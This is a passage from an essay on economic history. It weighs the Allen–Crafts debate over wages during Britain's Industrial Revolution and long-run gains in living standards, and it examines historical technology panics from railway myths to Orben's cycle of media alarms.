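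Allen estimates that the rest of the gain went to the owners of capital. Their rate of profit roughly doubled, from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell from about 60 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Allen built a model to explain the pause in wage growth. New inventions raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. In the model only property owners save, and their larger profits paid for the factories and machines that the inventions required. On this view, the pause helped pay for industrialisation. By about 1850 investment had caught up, and wages began to rise in line with output.

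Allen also considered bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which Ricardo had complained of in his 1819 speech, kept it expensive until 1846 by restricting grain imports. Allen set these causes aside because his model fit the historical record well without them. That fit is a reason to take the model seriously, but it doesn't show that expensive food was unimportant.

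### Crafts's reply

Newer estimates of national output let Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, check these results. He found that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46, and the newer data gave almost the same answer. He kept Allen's own wage series, although others are more cheerful. His figures set 1770 at 100, except for the labour share:

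| | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 |

By 1820 output per worker had risen by 15.9 per cent and the consumption wage, which measures what workers could buy, by 11.6 per cent. Crafts emphasises how close these numbers are, but the choice of 1820 favours his argument. By 1840 the gap was much wider, with output per worker up 43.9 per cent and the consumption wage up 27.1 per cent, and it did not become small again until about 1850. Workers' purchasing power lagged behind output for a couple of decades, though by less than Allen thought.

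The larger disagreement is about who received the difference, and it depends on the distinction between the two kinds of real wage in the table. The consumption wage is the money wage divided by the price of what workers buy, such as bread, rent and clothes. The product wage is the same money wage divided by the average price of everything the country produces.

A hypothetical mill hand earns £20 a year making cloth that sells for £40. Better machines double the amount of cloth, and its price per yard halves. The year's cloth still sells for £40, and the mill hand still earns half of that. The wage now buys twice as much cloth, in step with output, but no more bread. The gain has gone to whoever buys the cloth, not to the owner. Many buyers of British cloth were abroad, and between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the price of imports.

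So the consumption wage is the right measure of how workers lived, and the product wage is the right one for working out their share of income. That share is total wages divided by the value of national output, or *wL*/*pY*, where *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the average price of output and *Y* its quantity. This is the same as the product wage, *w*/*p*, divided by output per worker, *Y*/*L*. Given the share in one year, Crafts can therefore find it in any other year *t*:

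share in year *t* = share in base year × (rise in *w*/*p*) ÷ (rise in *Y*/*L*)

Each "rise" is the later figure divided by the earlier one. Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800, Allen's average for the 1790s. By 1840 the product wage had gone from 104.2 to 139.8, a rise of 1.342, and output per worker from 113.8 to 143.9, a rise of 1.264. The labour share in 1840 is therefore 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264, or 59.2 per cent. Using the consumption wage instead gives 51.3 per cent, close to Allen's 49 per cent for that year. Most of the disagreement over the labour share in 1840 therefore comes from the choice of prices used to adjust wages for inflation.

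Crafts prints a labour share of 60.2 per cent for 1860, but his own wage and output figures give 62.1. The possible error doesn't affect his argument, because both numbers are above the share in 1800 and far above Allen's 44.4 per cent. In Crafts's figures, the share was lowest in 1800, before most of the machines were introduced. In the version he published in 2022, Crafts also concluded that the labour share changed little.

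Allen had partly foreseen this objection. He recalculated the shares in the money of the day, which avoids the problem of choosing between price indexes, and still found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But he had to rely on older estimates of national income, which he adjusted himself. Crafts has better data on output, and his result is closer to other historians' estimates of the share, so his case is probably stronger on this point.

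Crafts estimates that profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. He describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. The shift did not help workers, but it did not come out of their share of income either.

If the owners did not take the workers' share, wages must have grown slowly for some other reason. Crafts argues that there was little growth to share. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, and had its greatest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers. Crafts concludes that economists who want a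 precedent for fast labour-saving technology must look elsewhere. Because machines raised output slowly in this period, it also cannot show that workers would be safe if machines raised output fast.

### More cheerful wages, and more people

Other historians think wages rose faster. Crafts calculates that between 1780 and 1840 real wages rose by 46.5 per cent in the economic historian Gregory Clark's series and by 35 per cent in one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Allen finds Clark's work unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series. Acemoglu and Johnson, who side with Allen on prices, report four estimates for 1770 to 1833, ranging from 8 to 40 per cent. The records are too thin to narrow that range much. Even Clark's 46.5 per cent is only about 0.6 per cent a year, which few workers would have noticed from one year to the next.

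Population growth offers an explanation that has little to do with either machines or greed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, argue that Britain's rapidly growing population held wages down. When land is limited, each extra worker has less of it to work with and adds less to output. In the simplest version of their model,

*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

where *w* is the real wage, *a* is productivity, *l* is the number of workers (all three in logarithms) and *φ* is a constant. The number *α* says how strongly wages fall as the workforce grows. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it partly from the Black Death of 1348 and the plagues that followed, when England lost half its people and wages rose steeply. During the Industrial Revolution the same process ran in reverse, although it weakened as coal and steam made production less dependent on land.

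Crafts compares population growth of 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820 with the little under 0.5 per cent that the older economy could support without wages falling. By 1820 there were about 35 per cent more people than the slower rate would have produced. In earlier centuries, that many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages instead rose by 11.6 per cent, which Crafts calls "really quite a good outcome".

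This is a strong argument that workers would have been worse off without industrial growth, but a weaker reply to Acemoglu and Johnson. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers compete for workers and pay them their marginal product, which they admit is a strong assumption. A model with that assumption leaves out laws against unions and agreements among mill owners, so it can't show that those laws and agreements made no difference.

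### Health, height and hours

None of these series measures what people gave up or endured to earn their wages. In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time concerned matters outside any cost-of-living index. O'Connor includes health, working hours, child labour, security and independence among these matters.

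The towns were dangerous to live in. Between 1801 and 1831 Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 and Leeds from 53,000 to 123,000, and sewers and clean water did not keep up. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies, or about 215 people to each. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread easily in such places, and death rates rose from the 1820s. Mokyr thinks conditions in the cities may have kept getting worse until at least the 1850s.

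Adult height is a rough guide to how well people ate and how often they fell ill as children, which is why Kemp could use skeletons to judge life after Rome fell. British soldiers born around the middle of the nineteenth century were on average shorter than those born a generation earlier, which suggests worse childhoods at a time when wages had begun to rise. But the army relied on volunteers, and if better civilian jobs drew away the taller and healthier men, recruits would have become shorter even if the population had not.

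Some historians think that the gains outweighed the harms. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Atkinson (2025) quotes a 1983 article in the *Economic History Review* that found large material gains after 1820, even with health and the environment included. But Allen and others adopted a wage index published in 1998 that shows smaller gains.

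People also worked more days a year. Few records show how many days people worked, so most older wage series estimate a year's income by multiplying a day's pay by 250. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2016) instead uses the pay of men hired by the year, including the value of their food and lodging. If day labourers earned about the same in a year, dividing that income by the daily wage gives the number of days they worked. For the industrial period, the result is as many as 325 days.

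That would leave 40 days off, fewer than the number of Sundays in a year, so the assumption of equal earnings may be somewhat wrong. But the historian Hans-Joachim Voth has also estimated a working year of up to 330 days. A man who works 325 days instead of 250 earns 30 per cent more without any rise in his daily pay. Humphries and Weisdorf think that longer work drove the growth they find, so some of the improvement in their series is pay for time that workers used to have off.

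Their series also covers only men. If a wife had lost her spinning work, a family could be poorer even though the husband's pay had risen. Many families sent their children out to earn, and child labour increased among children born between 1791 and 1850, particularly in factories and mines.

### What the two sides accept

Crafts is more optimistic about workers' share than Acemoglu and Johnson, but calls the effect of machines on some workers "devastating", giving the handloom weavers and the threshers as examples. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that employment grew in a wide range of industries and that there was no mass unemployment. Total output grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1770 and 1800, 1.6 per cent over the next thirty years and 2.3 per cent over the thirty after that. The population also grew over these ninety years, so Britain was not collapsing, even though some of its people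 lived badly.

New kinds of work appeared, perhaps earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Crafts cites figures showing that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. But this growth did not necessarily help the people machines had displaced, since a fifty-year-old weaver was unlikely to become a clerk.

Both sides also accept that the improvement was slow to arrive. Acemoglu and Johnson find wide agreement that real wages across the economy rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s and were rising steadily by the mid-to-late 1830s. A weaver who was 25 in 1806, when weaving still paid twice as much as factory work, would have been in his fifties by then.

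## How living standards rose after 1850, and how much technology explains

The weavers' descendants became far richer. Output per person in Britain was about $4,300 in 1850 and $37,300 in 2016, in 2011 US dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries. These estimates come from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison on incomes over the very long run. Bolt and van Zanden give these averages from it:

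| Output per person, in 2011 US dollars | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 2,678 | 4,724 | 7,263 | 38,511 |
| East Asia | 900 | 1,086 | 1,122 | 15,698 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 994 | 1,070 | 6,991 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 800 | 850 | 1,323 | 3,491 |
| World | 1,225 | 2,212 | 3,351 | 14,700 |

Average world income per person has risen twelvefold since 1850, but most of Asia gained very little before 1950. The older figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics fully cover output before 1900, and Bolt and van Zanden call most of their African estimates before 1950 highly speculative. Even if the world of 1850 was twice as rich as they estimate, incomes would still have risen sixfold.

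### Longer lives, less poverty, shorter hours

World life expectancy at birth rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. This is how long the average baby would live if death rates at each age stayed as they were in the year of its birth. Deaths in childhood pull the average down, so a figure of 32 doesn't mean that most adults died at 32. In pre-modern times every second child died, according to Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty*. Today fewer than one in twenty dies before the age of 15, and adults live longer too.

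Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, estimates that 76 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. His poverty line is the cost of the cheapest local foods that supply 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day, plus an allowance for some vitamins and iron, and for housing, clothing and heating. By this measure, most people were extremely poor until the 1950s.

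Moatsos's food price data begin only in 1924, and he gives every region's 1820 estimate the lowest of four quality grades. The number of people in extreme poverty was almost the same in 2018 (764 million) as in 1820 (757 million). But world population grew more than sevenfold, so the number living above the extreme poverty line rose from about 240 million to nearly seven billion.

The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day in 2021 prices. Its *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts the global rate at 60 per cent in 1950 and 10 per cent in 2025. China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and extreme poverty in India began to fall about a decade after China's. Progress elsewhere was much more modest. Roser (2019) suggested that newspapers could have run the headline "The number of people in extreme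 poverty fell by 130,000 since yesterday" every day since 1990. They could not run it now, because progress has stalled over the past decade. The World Bank (2026) counts 824 million people below its line in 2024.

People in rich countries also work less than they did in the 19th century. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The Times They Are Not Changin'*, put the German working year in 1870 at nearly 3,300 hours. By 2017 the average was about 1,350. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the early figure covers full-time production workers and the later one includes part-timers. But a full-time German worker today still has far more free time than one in 1870.

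### The price of light

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. It took more than five hours in 1800, with tallow candles, and less than half a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb.

Official price indexes missed most of this fall. Statisticians tracked the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity separately from year to year, so they didn't count the saving when a household switched to a better kind of light. Nordhaus found that, over two centuries, conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light roughly a thousandfold. If they made similar errors with other goods, real wages have grown faster than standard estimates show. Light is an unusually favourable case,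 though. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1800, and no invention has cut the price of city land by anything like as much.

### What technology contributed

Cheaper goods were only part of the gain. New industries also brought new occupations. The car, for example, ruined carriage makers and stable owners but created work in oil, motels and drive-in cinemas (Knowable Magazine, *What happens to the weavers?*). In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs of kinds that did not exist in 1940. Factories began making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, which now helps to grow the food of nearly half the world's people. Vaccines and clean water prevented infections that even the rich could not previously avoid.

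Robert Solow tried in 1957 to measure how much of American growth came from better technology. He split it into two parts:

growth in output per hour = *s* × growth in capital per hour + *A*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and *A* is whatever growth the extra capital can't explain. Output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed one eighth of the increase to extra capital and seven eighths to *A*, which he called technical change. But because *A* is a remainder, it also includes better schooling, better management and errors in the data. Solow's result is good evidence that Americans did not get richer just by adding more of the same equipment, but weaker evidence of how much invention alone contributed.

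Technology improved health directly as well as by raising incomes. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that, at a given level of national income, life expectancy was much higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those decades. Much of the rest came from vaccines, drugs, insecticides and public health programmes, which poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich.

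The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has tried to explain why the improvements kept coming. Earlier societies invented windmills and the printing press, but each burst of progress petered out. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr divides useful knowledge into knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. People who know only how to do something must improve it by trial and error. Edward Jenner introduced his smallpox vaccine in 1796 without knowing why it worked, and nearly ninety years passed before anyone developed a vaccine against another human disease. By then Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch had shown that microbes cause disease, so researchers knew what to look for and engineers knew what to remove from drinking water.

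Craftsmen helped scientists in return by building better instruments and machines that worked before anyone could explain why. Mokyr traces this exchange to the Enlightenment, when European scholars and artisans increasingly published what they knew. He adds that Britain had unusually skilled mechanics and a government that would not let threatened trades block new machines. On his account, the troops who put down the Luddites helped sustain growth, although the croppers did not benefit from it.

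Mokyr, like Crafts, concludes that without new technology, population growth could have made Britons poorer during Engels' pause, according to Clark Nardinelli's summary of the debate for Econlib.

### Invention or politics

A family can't buy a sewer system the way it can buy a lamp. London began building its great sewers only after the stench of the Thames reached Parliament in the summer of 1858. When cholera returned in 1866, most of the deaths were in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet working. Governments also ran vaccination campaigns and made children go to school.

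Researchers disagree about how much public works reduced death rates. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in major American cities in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect. Better food and housing, which families could buy as their incomes rose, probably also reduced death rates.

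Acemoglu and Johnson argue more broadly that most people shared in the gains only because workers and reformers fought for them. Knowable Magazine lists some of the British reforms. In 1832 industrial cities such as Manchester gained seats in Parliament. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labour and sent inspectors to enforce the rules, and in the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which made food cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson also give a large role to trade unions and the later extension of the vote. Unions could win workers a larger share of profits, and an employer who had to pay well had a reason to choose machines that made workers more productive.

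Those who credit markets and invention reply that growth was large enough to outweigh rising inequality. Nardinelli cites estimates that British income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860, while the share going to the poorest 65 per cent fell from 29 to 25 per cent. Their average income still rose by more than 70 per cent (2 × 25 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.72), without any need for redistribution.

The order of events also counts against part of Acemoglu and Johnson's case. The vote and the unions may have made the rise in real wages faster or fairer, but they can't have started it. Real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 in towns and 1884 in the countryside. Unions enrolled only a small minority of workers until late in the century.

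The political argument is stronger for working hours. A mill worker who would have given up some pay for a shorter day could not leave at six if the engine ran until eight. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and since the mills could hardly run without them, many men's hours fell too. Higher productivity made the shorter day affordable, but workers needed a law to get it.

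China is the hardest case for explanations that credit either workers' political power or technology alone. The largest fall in poverty on record took place there without competitive national elections or independent unions, so workers can share in growth without first winning political power. But technology was not enough either. In 1950 China's output per person was only $799, although electric light, vaccines and artificial fertiliser had existed for decades. Rapid growth came after 1978, when the government let farmers sell produce for profit and opened the country to foreign firms and their machines. Gains on this scale required both inventions and institutions that let people use them, but those institutions did not have to be the same as Britain's.

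### People outside the average

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a labour-saving machine that led to more forced labour. It separated cotton fibre from its seeds, which was so slow by hand that the crop had not been worth growing in most of the American South. Censuses counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. By the 1850s, enslaved people were growing most of the cotton that British mills used. Slavery was much older than the gin, and not all enslaved people worked in cotton, but owners and traders moved roughly a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands, breaking up many families. Cheaper cloth and a higher demand for labour did not help enslaved people, who received no wages and could not leave.

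Indian textile workers lost their markets to British mills. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*, report that India produced about a quarter of the world's industrial output in 1750 and only 2 per cent in 1900. Much of that change reflects growth elsewhere, and they trace India's early losses partly to the break-up of the Mughal empire, which came before mechanisation. India's new industries did not make up for the loss the way Britain's eventually did. In Bolt and van Zanden's estimates, output per person in South and Southeast Asia fell from $929 in 1820 to $850 in 1870 and was still only $1,070 in 1950, so a Bengali weaver's family could have gone generations without seeing much of the rise in living standards.

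Many people are still extremely poor, including 43 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Our World in Data. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* calculates that average consumption worldwide rose from about $13 a day in 1990 to $22 in 2026, while that of the extremely poor rose only from $1.80 to $1.95. This comparison understates progress, because anyone who gets above $3 a day leaves the group, so its average can never reach $3 however many people escape. But the group's average has fallen over the past decade, and people have nearly stopped escaping extreme poverty.

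### Why richer does not mean safer

Since 1850, no new technology has left most people permanently poorer. Incomes, health and free time all improved through several waves of machinery that people had expected to ruin them. The gains could take a lifetime to arrive, or several lifetimes in India, so this record is little comfort to a particular worker. But it is strong evidence that technology does not usually make most people permanently poorer.

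The rise in living standards is much weaker evidence that technology is safe, partly because averages can hide disasters. World output per person was higher in 1950 than in 1940, although the Second World War had killed tens of millions of people in between. Output per person divides production by the number of people still alive, so it does not count the dead. Average wages can hide deaths in the same way, as when English wages rose after the Black Death.

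Life expectancy does fall when many people die at once. Our World in Data points to sharp falls during China's famine of 1959 to 1961, the AIDS epidemic in Africa, the Rwandan genocide and the COVID-19 pandemic. The long-run average recovered each time, which shows that people recovered from losses of that size. None of them came close to ending civilisation.

An invention can also both raise living standards and add to the danger. Germany used the process that makes nitrogen fertiliser to produce explosives in the First World War, after the British navy had cut off German imports of nitrate from Chile. Average living standards can therefore rise for a long time while the chance of a single very large loss grows. Between 1950 and 2010, world output per person grew fastest in the 1960s, the decade in which the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear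 war.

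## Alarm over railways, telephones, radio and television, 1830 to 2000

Railways, telephones, radio and television all alarmed people when they were new, and writers who distrust warnings about technology often list these alarms. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argues that because so many panics about new media "failed the test of time", readers should be even warier of the latest panic. The lists usually start with Plato's objections to writing. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* adds Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who complained in the 1470s that cheap printed books taught girls sinfulness from Ovid and ruined men who copied books by hand.

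Some of the best-known examples on these lists are probably not genuine.

### Quotations without a source

Germany's first steam railway opened in Bavaria in 1835. According to a popular story, the kingdom's medical board advised the government at about that time to ban steam travel because the speed would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*. The board supposedly added that even the sight of a passing train could cause the illness, so if people insisted on travelling, the state should at least build a six-foot fence on both sides of the track.

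*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994) follows the story of the medical report from one book to the next. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke used it to ridicule the southern Germans, later historians cited one another, and Adolf Hitler sneered at the supposed experts in *Mein Kampf*. Researchers have searched the Bavarian archives for the report many times and never found it, and the transport archive in Nuremberg eventually decided that it had never existed. One account traces the story to a barber who also treated the sick and raged that steam and speed would make people ill. Gizmodo Australia has nevertheless retold the story of the report as fact.

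Dionysius Lardner, a professor in London, supposedly said that passengers on fast trains would "die of asphyxia". Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia*, a column on a motoring website, says there is no record that he held this opinion. The quotation may be a garbled version of a more sensible worry, since IFLScience's *People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains* quotes early critics who thought that fumes would suffocate passengers in long tunnels. Lardner did wrongly tell Parliament that if a train's brakes failed on the slope of the proposed Box Tunnel, it would reach more than 120 miles an hour and break up. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel replied that Lardner had forgotten friction and air resistance.

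The claim in IFLScience's headline comes from a remark by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell in a modern interview, not from a Victorian source. Another often-repeated example is an 1875 warning to the US Congress that petrol-driven "horseless carriages" would displace horses and "wreck our agriculture", but Snopes points out that nobody used the term "horseless carriage" for such vehicles until the 1890s.

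People were certainly afraid of the railways, but the popular quotations make their fears sound sillier than they were and attribute them to more eminent people. For example, if one account is right, a warning attributed to a royal medical board came from a barber.

### What railway passengers had to fear

In 1862 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report, *Influence of Railway Travelling on Public Health*, which included a complaint that stiff carriage springs gave passengers a "most disagreeable short bump" on rough track. The critic G. H. Lewes then weighed the claims of "alarmists" and "optimists" in an essay that SciPer's *Effect of Railways on Health* summarises. He thought railway accidents insignificant compared with those of the coaching days, but he objected to the draughts, smoke and noise. He also doubted that living by the sea at Brighton did a man enough good to make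 up for the daily journey, and cited a warning that reading a shaking page strained the eyes and caused headaches.

A more serious dispute concerned "railway spine", in which people who had come through a crash without obvious injury suffered for years afterwards. The surgeon John Eric Erichsen blamed hidden damage to the spine, and doctors argued over the diagnosis in court for decades. According to Hektoen International, the American neurologist Francis Dercum later examined the brains and spinal cords of two such patients under a microscope and found nothing wrong. Erichsen was wrong about the cause, but the patients had been ill.

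Railways also killed people. On 8 May 1842 a locomotive's axle broke on the line from Versailles to Paris, and the carriages behind it piled up and caught fire. At least 52 people died, many because the railway locked passengers in. *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (Fressoz, 2007) describes how the Academy of Sciences debated why a new axle made of good iron had snapped. At the trial, the company's lawyers argued that progress required heroic sacrifice. The experts contradicted one another, so the court could not establish guilt and the victims received no compensation. But French railways stopped locking the doors, and engineers began to study how repeated stress cracks metal.

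Fressoz argues that public alarm helped to make technology safer. In 1823 Parisians protested against a gasholder ten times as big as the largest in London. One of them wrote that a single malfunction could kill 600,000 people. The government allowed the gasholder but imposed very strict technical rules, and no such disaster followed. The protesters surely exaggerated the danger, but the rules they provoked may have prevented a smaller disaster.

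### Eugène Huzar and the end of the world

One critic from the early railway age did predict a global catastrophe. Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer, published *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science") in 1855. He favoured progress but argued that scientists learn by experiment, so people discover the full effects of a new technique only after they have used it. He thought that as techniques became more powerful, the possible mistakes would become larger, and eventually one would be too large to survive. He used railway crashes to show how a tiny, unforeseen cause could now kill many people at once.

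Huzar's examples varied widely in quality. He wondered whether digging up coal might tilt the earth's axis, which it could not, and feared that someone might invent a substance that would set fire to the oceans. But he also suggested that within one or two centuries, factories, trains and steamships would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide and disturb "the world's harmony". This was a good guess, though he had no calculation to support it. He wanted scientists to prove that a large project was harmless before anyone began it, and he proposed a world council with the power to license mines, canals and the clearing of forests.

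According to Fressoz, every major French periodical reviewed Huzar's book, most of them favourably, and it had gone through three editions by 1865. This is some evidence against Landau-Taylor's claim that there was no popular fear of industrial collapse before the First World War, but it doesn't clearly refute it, because people can enjoy a book about the end of the world without expecting it to happen. Huzar also had no scientific standing, and he did not think railways themselves would destroy civilisation.

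### Telephones, radio, comics and television

Twentieth-century alarms about everyday inventions were mostly about the home and children. The sociologist Claude Fischer reports in *America Calling* (1992) that the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, asked its members in 1926 to discuss whether the telephone made men lazy and whether it broke up home life and the custom of visiting friends.

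Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers and cheap paperbacks had already alarmed parents. She still thought radio was worse, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Mary Preston linked crime dramas to nervousness in children, but nervous children may have been more drawn to frightening stories, or unhappy homes may have caused both the nervousness and the long hours of listening.

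In a 1954 book, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to "many children's maladjustments". He compared children to plants and said that a good gardener sprays the whole field without waiting to see which plants fall ill. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in *The New York Times*. New restrictions on comics followed, but Orben observes that adolescent aggression remained a problem. The historian Carol Tilley later went through Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

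Television was blamed next. An American government task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violence in the country, although an important earlier study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged doctors not to play down television's effects merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research".

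All these people had professional standing, and some were influential. Gruenberg feared for family life, Preston for children's health and Wertham for their behaviour, but none of these fears was a prediction that civilisation would end.

### Orben's cycle

Orben, a psychologist, argues that such alarms go through the same four stages each time. She calls the process Sisyphean because researchers have to start again with every new device.

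A panic begins when many people, especially children, take up a new technology. People tend to assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it. In one survey, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. If a worrying trend, such as a rise in youth crime, occurs at the same time, people are likely to blame the new technology. Editors, clergy and politicians then warn about its effect on groups with little power, usually children, but rarely worry about its effect on themselves.

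Politicians join in because doing so carries little political risk. They can appear to protect children and stand up to an industry while avoiding harder subjects such as poverty. Senator Estes Kefauver, who ran for president twice in the 1950s, gained publicity from an inquiry into comic books. But politicians seldom know what to do about the device, so they fund scientists to find out.

Scientists studying a new medium have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start with a broad question, such as whether radio harms children. After some years they find that the answer depends on the child, the programme and why the child is listening. They may also find that the influence runs both ways, as it could have in Preston's study. Researchers had examined age and sex differences among cinema audiences by 1933, yet others started again with broad questions about television, video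 games and social media.

In 1980 the philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control while it is new, when nobody yet knows its effects. By the time good evidence is available, the technology is part of ordinary life and is difficult and expensive to change. The public then starts to worry about a newer technology, and most of the earlier research is forgotten.

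Orben suggests that researchers ask narrower questions from the start, about a particular use of a device by a particular group over a stated period. She also wants governments to act earlier on incomplete evidence, keep watching the results, and favour technologies that are easy to correct.

Her account explains why the same fears return and why the evidence about them is so often poor. It also gives a reason to be careful with lists of past panics. If people stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, that does not show that radio was harmless. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. This may be because experience corrected a mistake or because it accustomed them to a real harm.

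The cycle cannot show which fears are correct, because events could follow much the same course if the technology were dangerous. In 1925 American public health scientists warned, correctly, that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Sales went ahead, the evidence took decades to build up, and the United States began to phase the lead out only in the 1970s, after cars and refineries had come to depend on it. Orben herself writes that even if seriously harmful digital technologies do not yet exist, it is "just a matter of time" until they do.

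### Were the doomers right?

In October 2025 the blogger algon33 went further in a post called *The Doomers Were Right*, arguing that most of the predictions usually listed as foolish came true. Books did make people value memory less, machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses, which some people had feared would undermine the social order, did help to bring about revolutions. Later generations do not count these changes as losses because their values changed too. Hardly anyone now minds being unable to recite an epic poem, but an ancient Greek might have thought such a life impoverished.

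This is a good criticism of anyone who treats every old warning as a joke. *Citizens Versus the Internet* makes a similar point about Socrates, who was "not necessarily wrong" about memory but did not foresee how much writing would make possible. Some of algon33's other examples are weaker. The post says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works but offers no data, and far more people can read now than before television. Choosing only the predictions that came true is no better than choosing only the ones that failed. Finding out how often such warnings are right would require collecting them without knowing the outcome, and neither side has done that here.

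algon33 accepts that even where the warnings came true, the benefits were worth it on the whole, and that those who gave the warnings often expected more destruction than occurred. A society can change so much that earlier generations would dislike it and still feed its people, keep order and produce more than before. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille. Anyone who had warned the king that coffee houses were dangerous to him would have been right, but the revolution ended a monarchy without ending French civilisation.

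## Warnings that bombers and nuclear weapons would end civilisation, 1918 to today

Evidence besides Huzar's 1855 book also casts doubt on Landau-Taylor's claim, in Palladium, that the public began to fear for civilisation only after the First World War.

### Fears before 1914

In April 1862, a month after an ironclad warship had shown that wooden navies were obsolete, the future historian Henry Adams wrote to his brother that science might one day control mankind's existence. He thought the human race might "commit suicide by blowing up the world" (reprinted in *Henry Adams' Prophecy*, American Heritage, 2024). The letter was private, so it isn't evidence of what the public feared.

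A year later the English writer Samuel Butler made a stranger prediction in a New Zealand newspaper. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* predicts that machines will evolve until they rule the earth and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. This would be subjection rather than collapse, and Butler thought people would probably be better off that way, but he then proposed destroying every machine at once. The letter also discusses the evolution of the tobacco pipe, so it is hard to know how serious he was.

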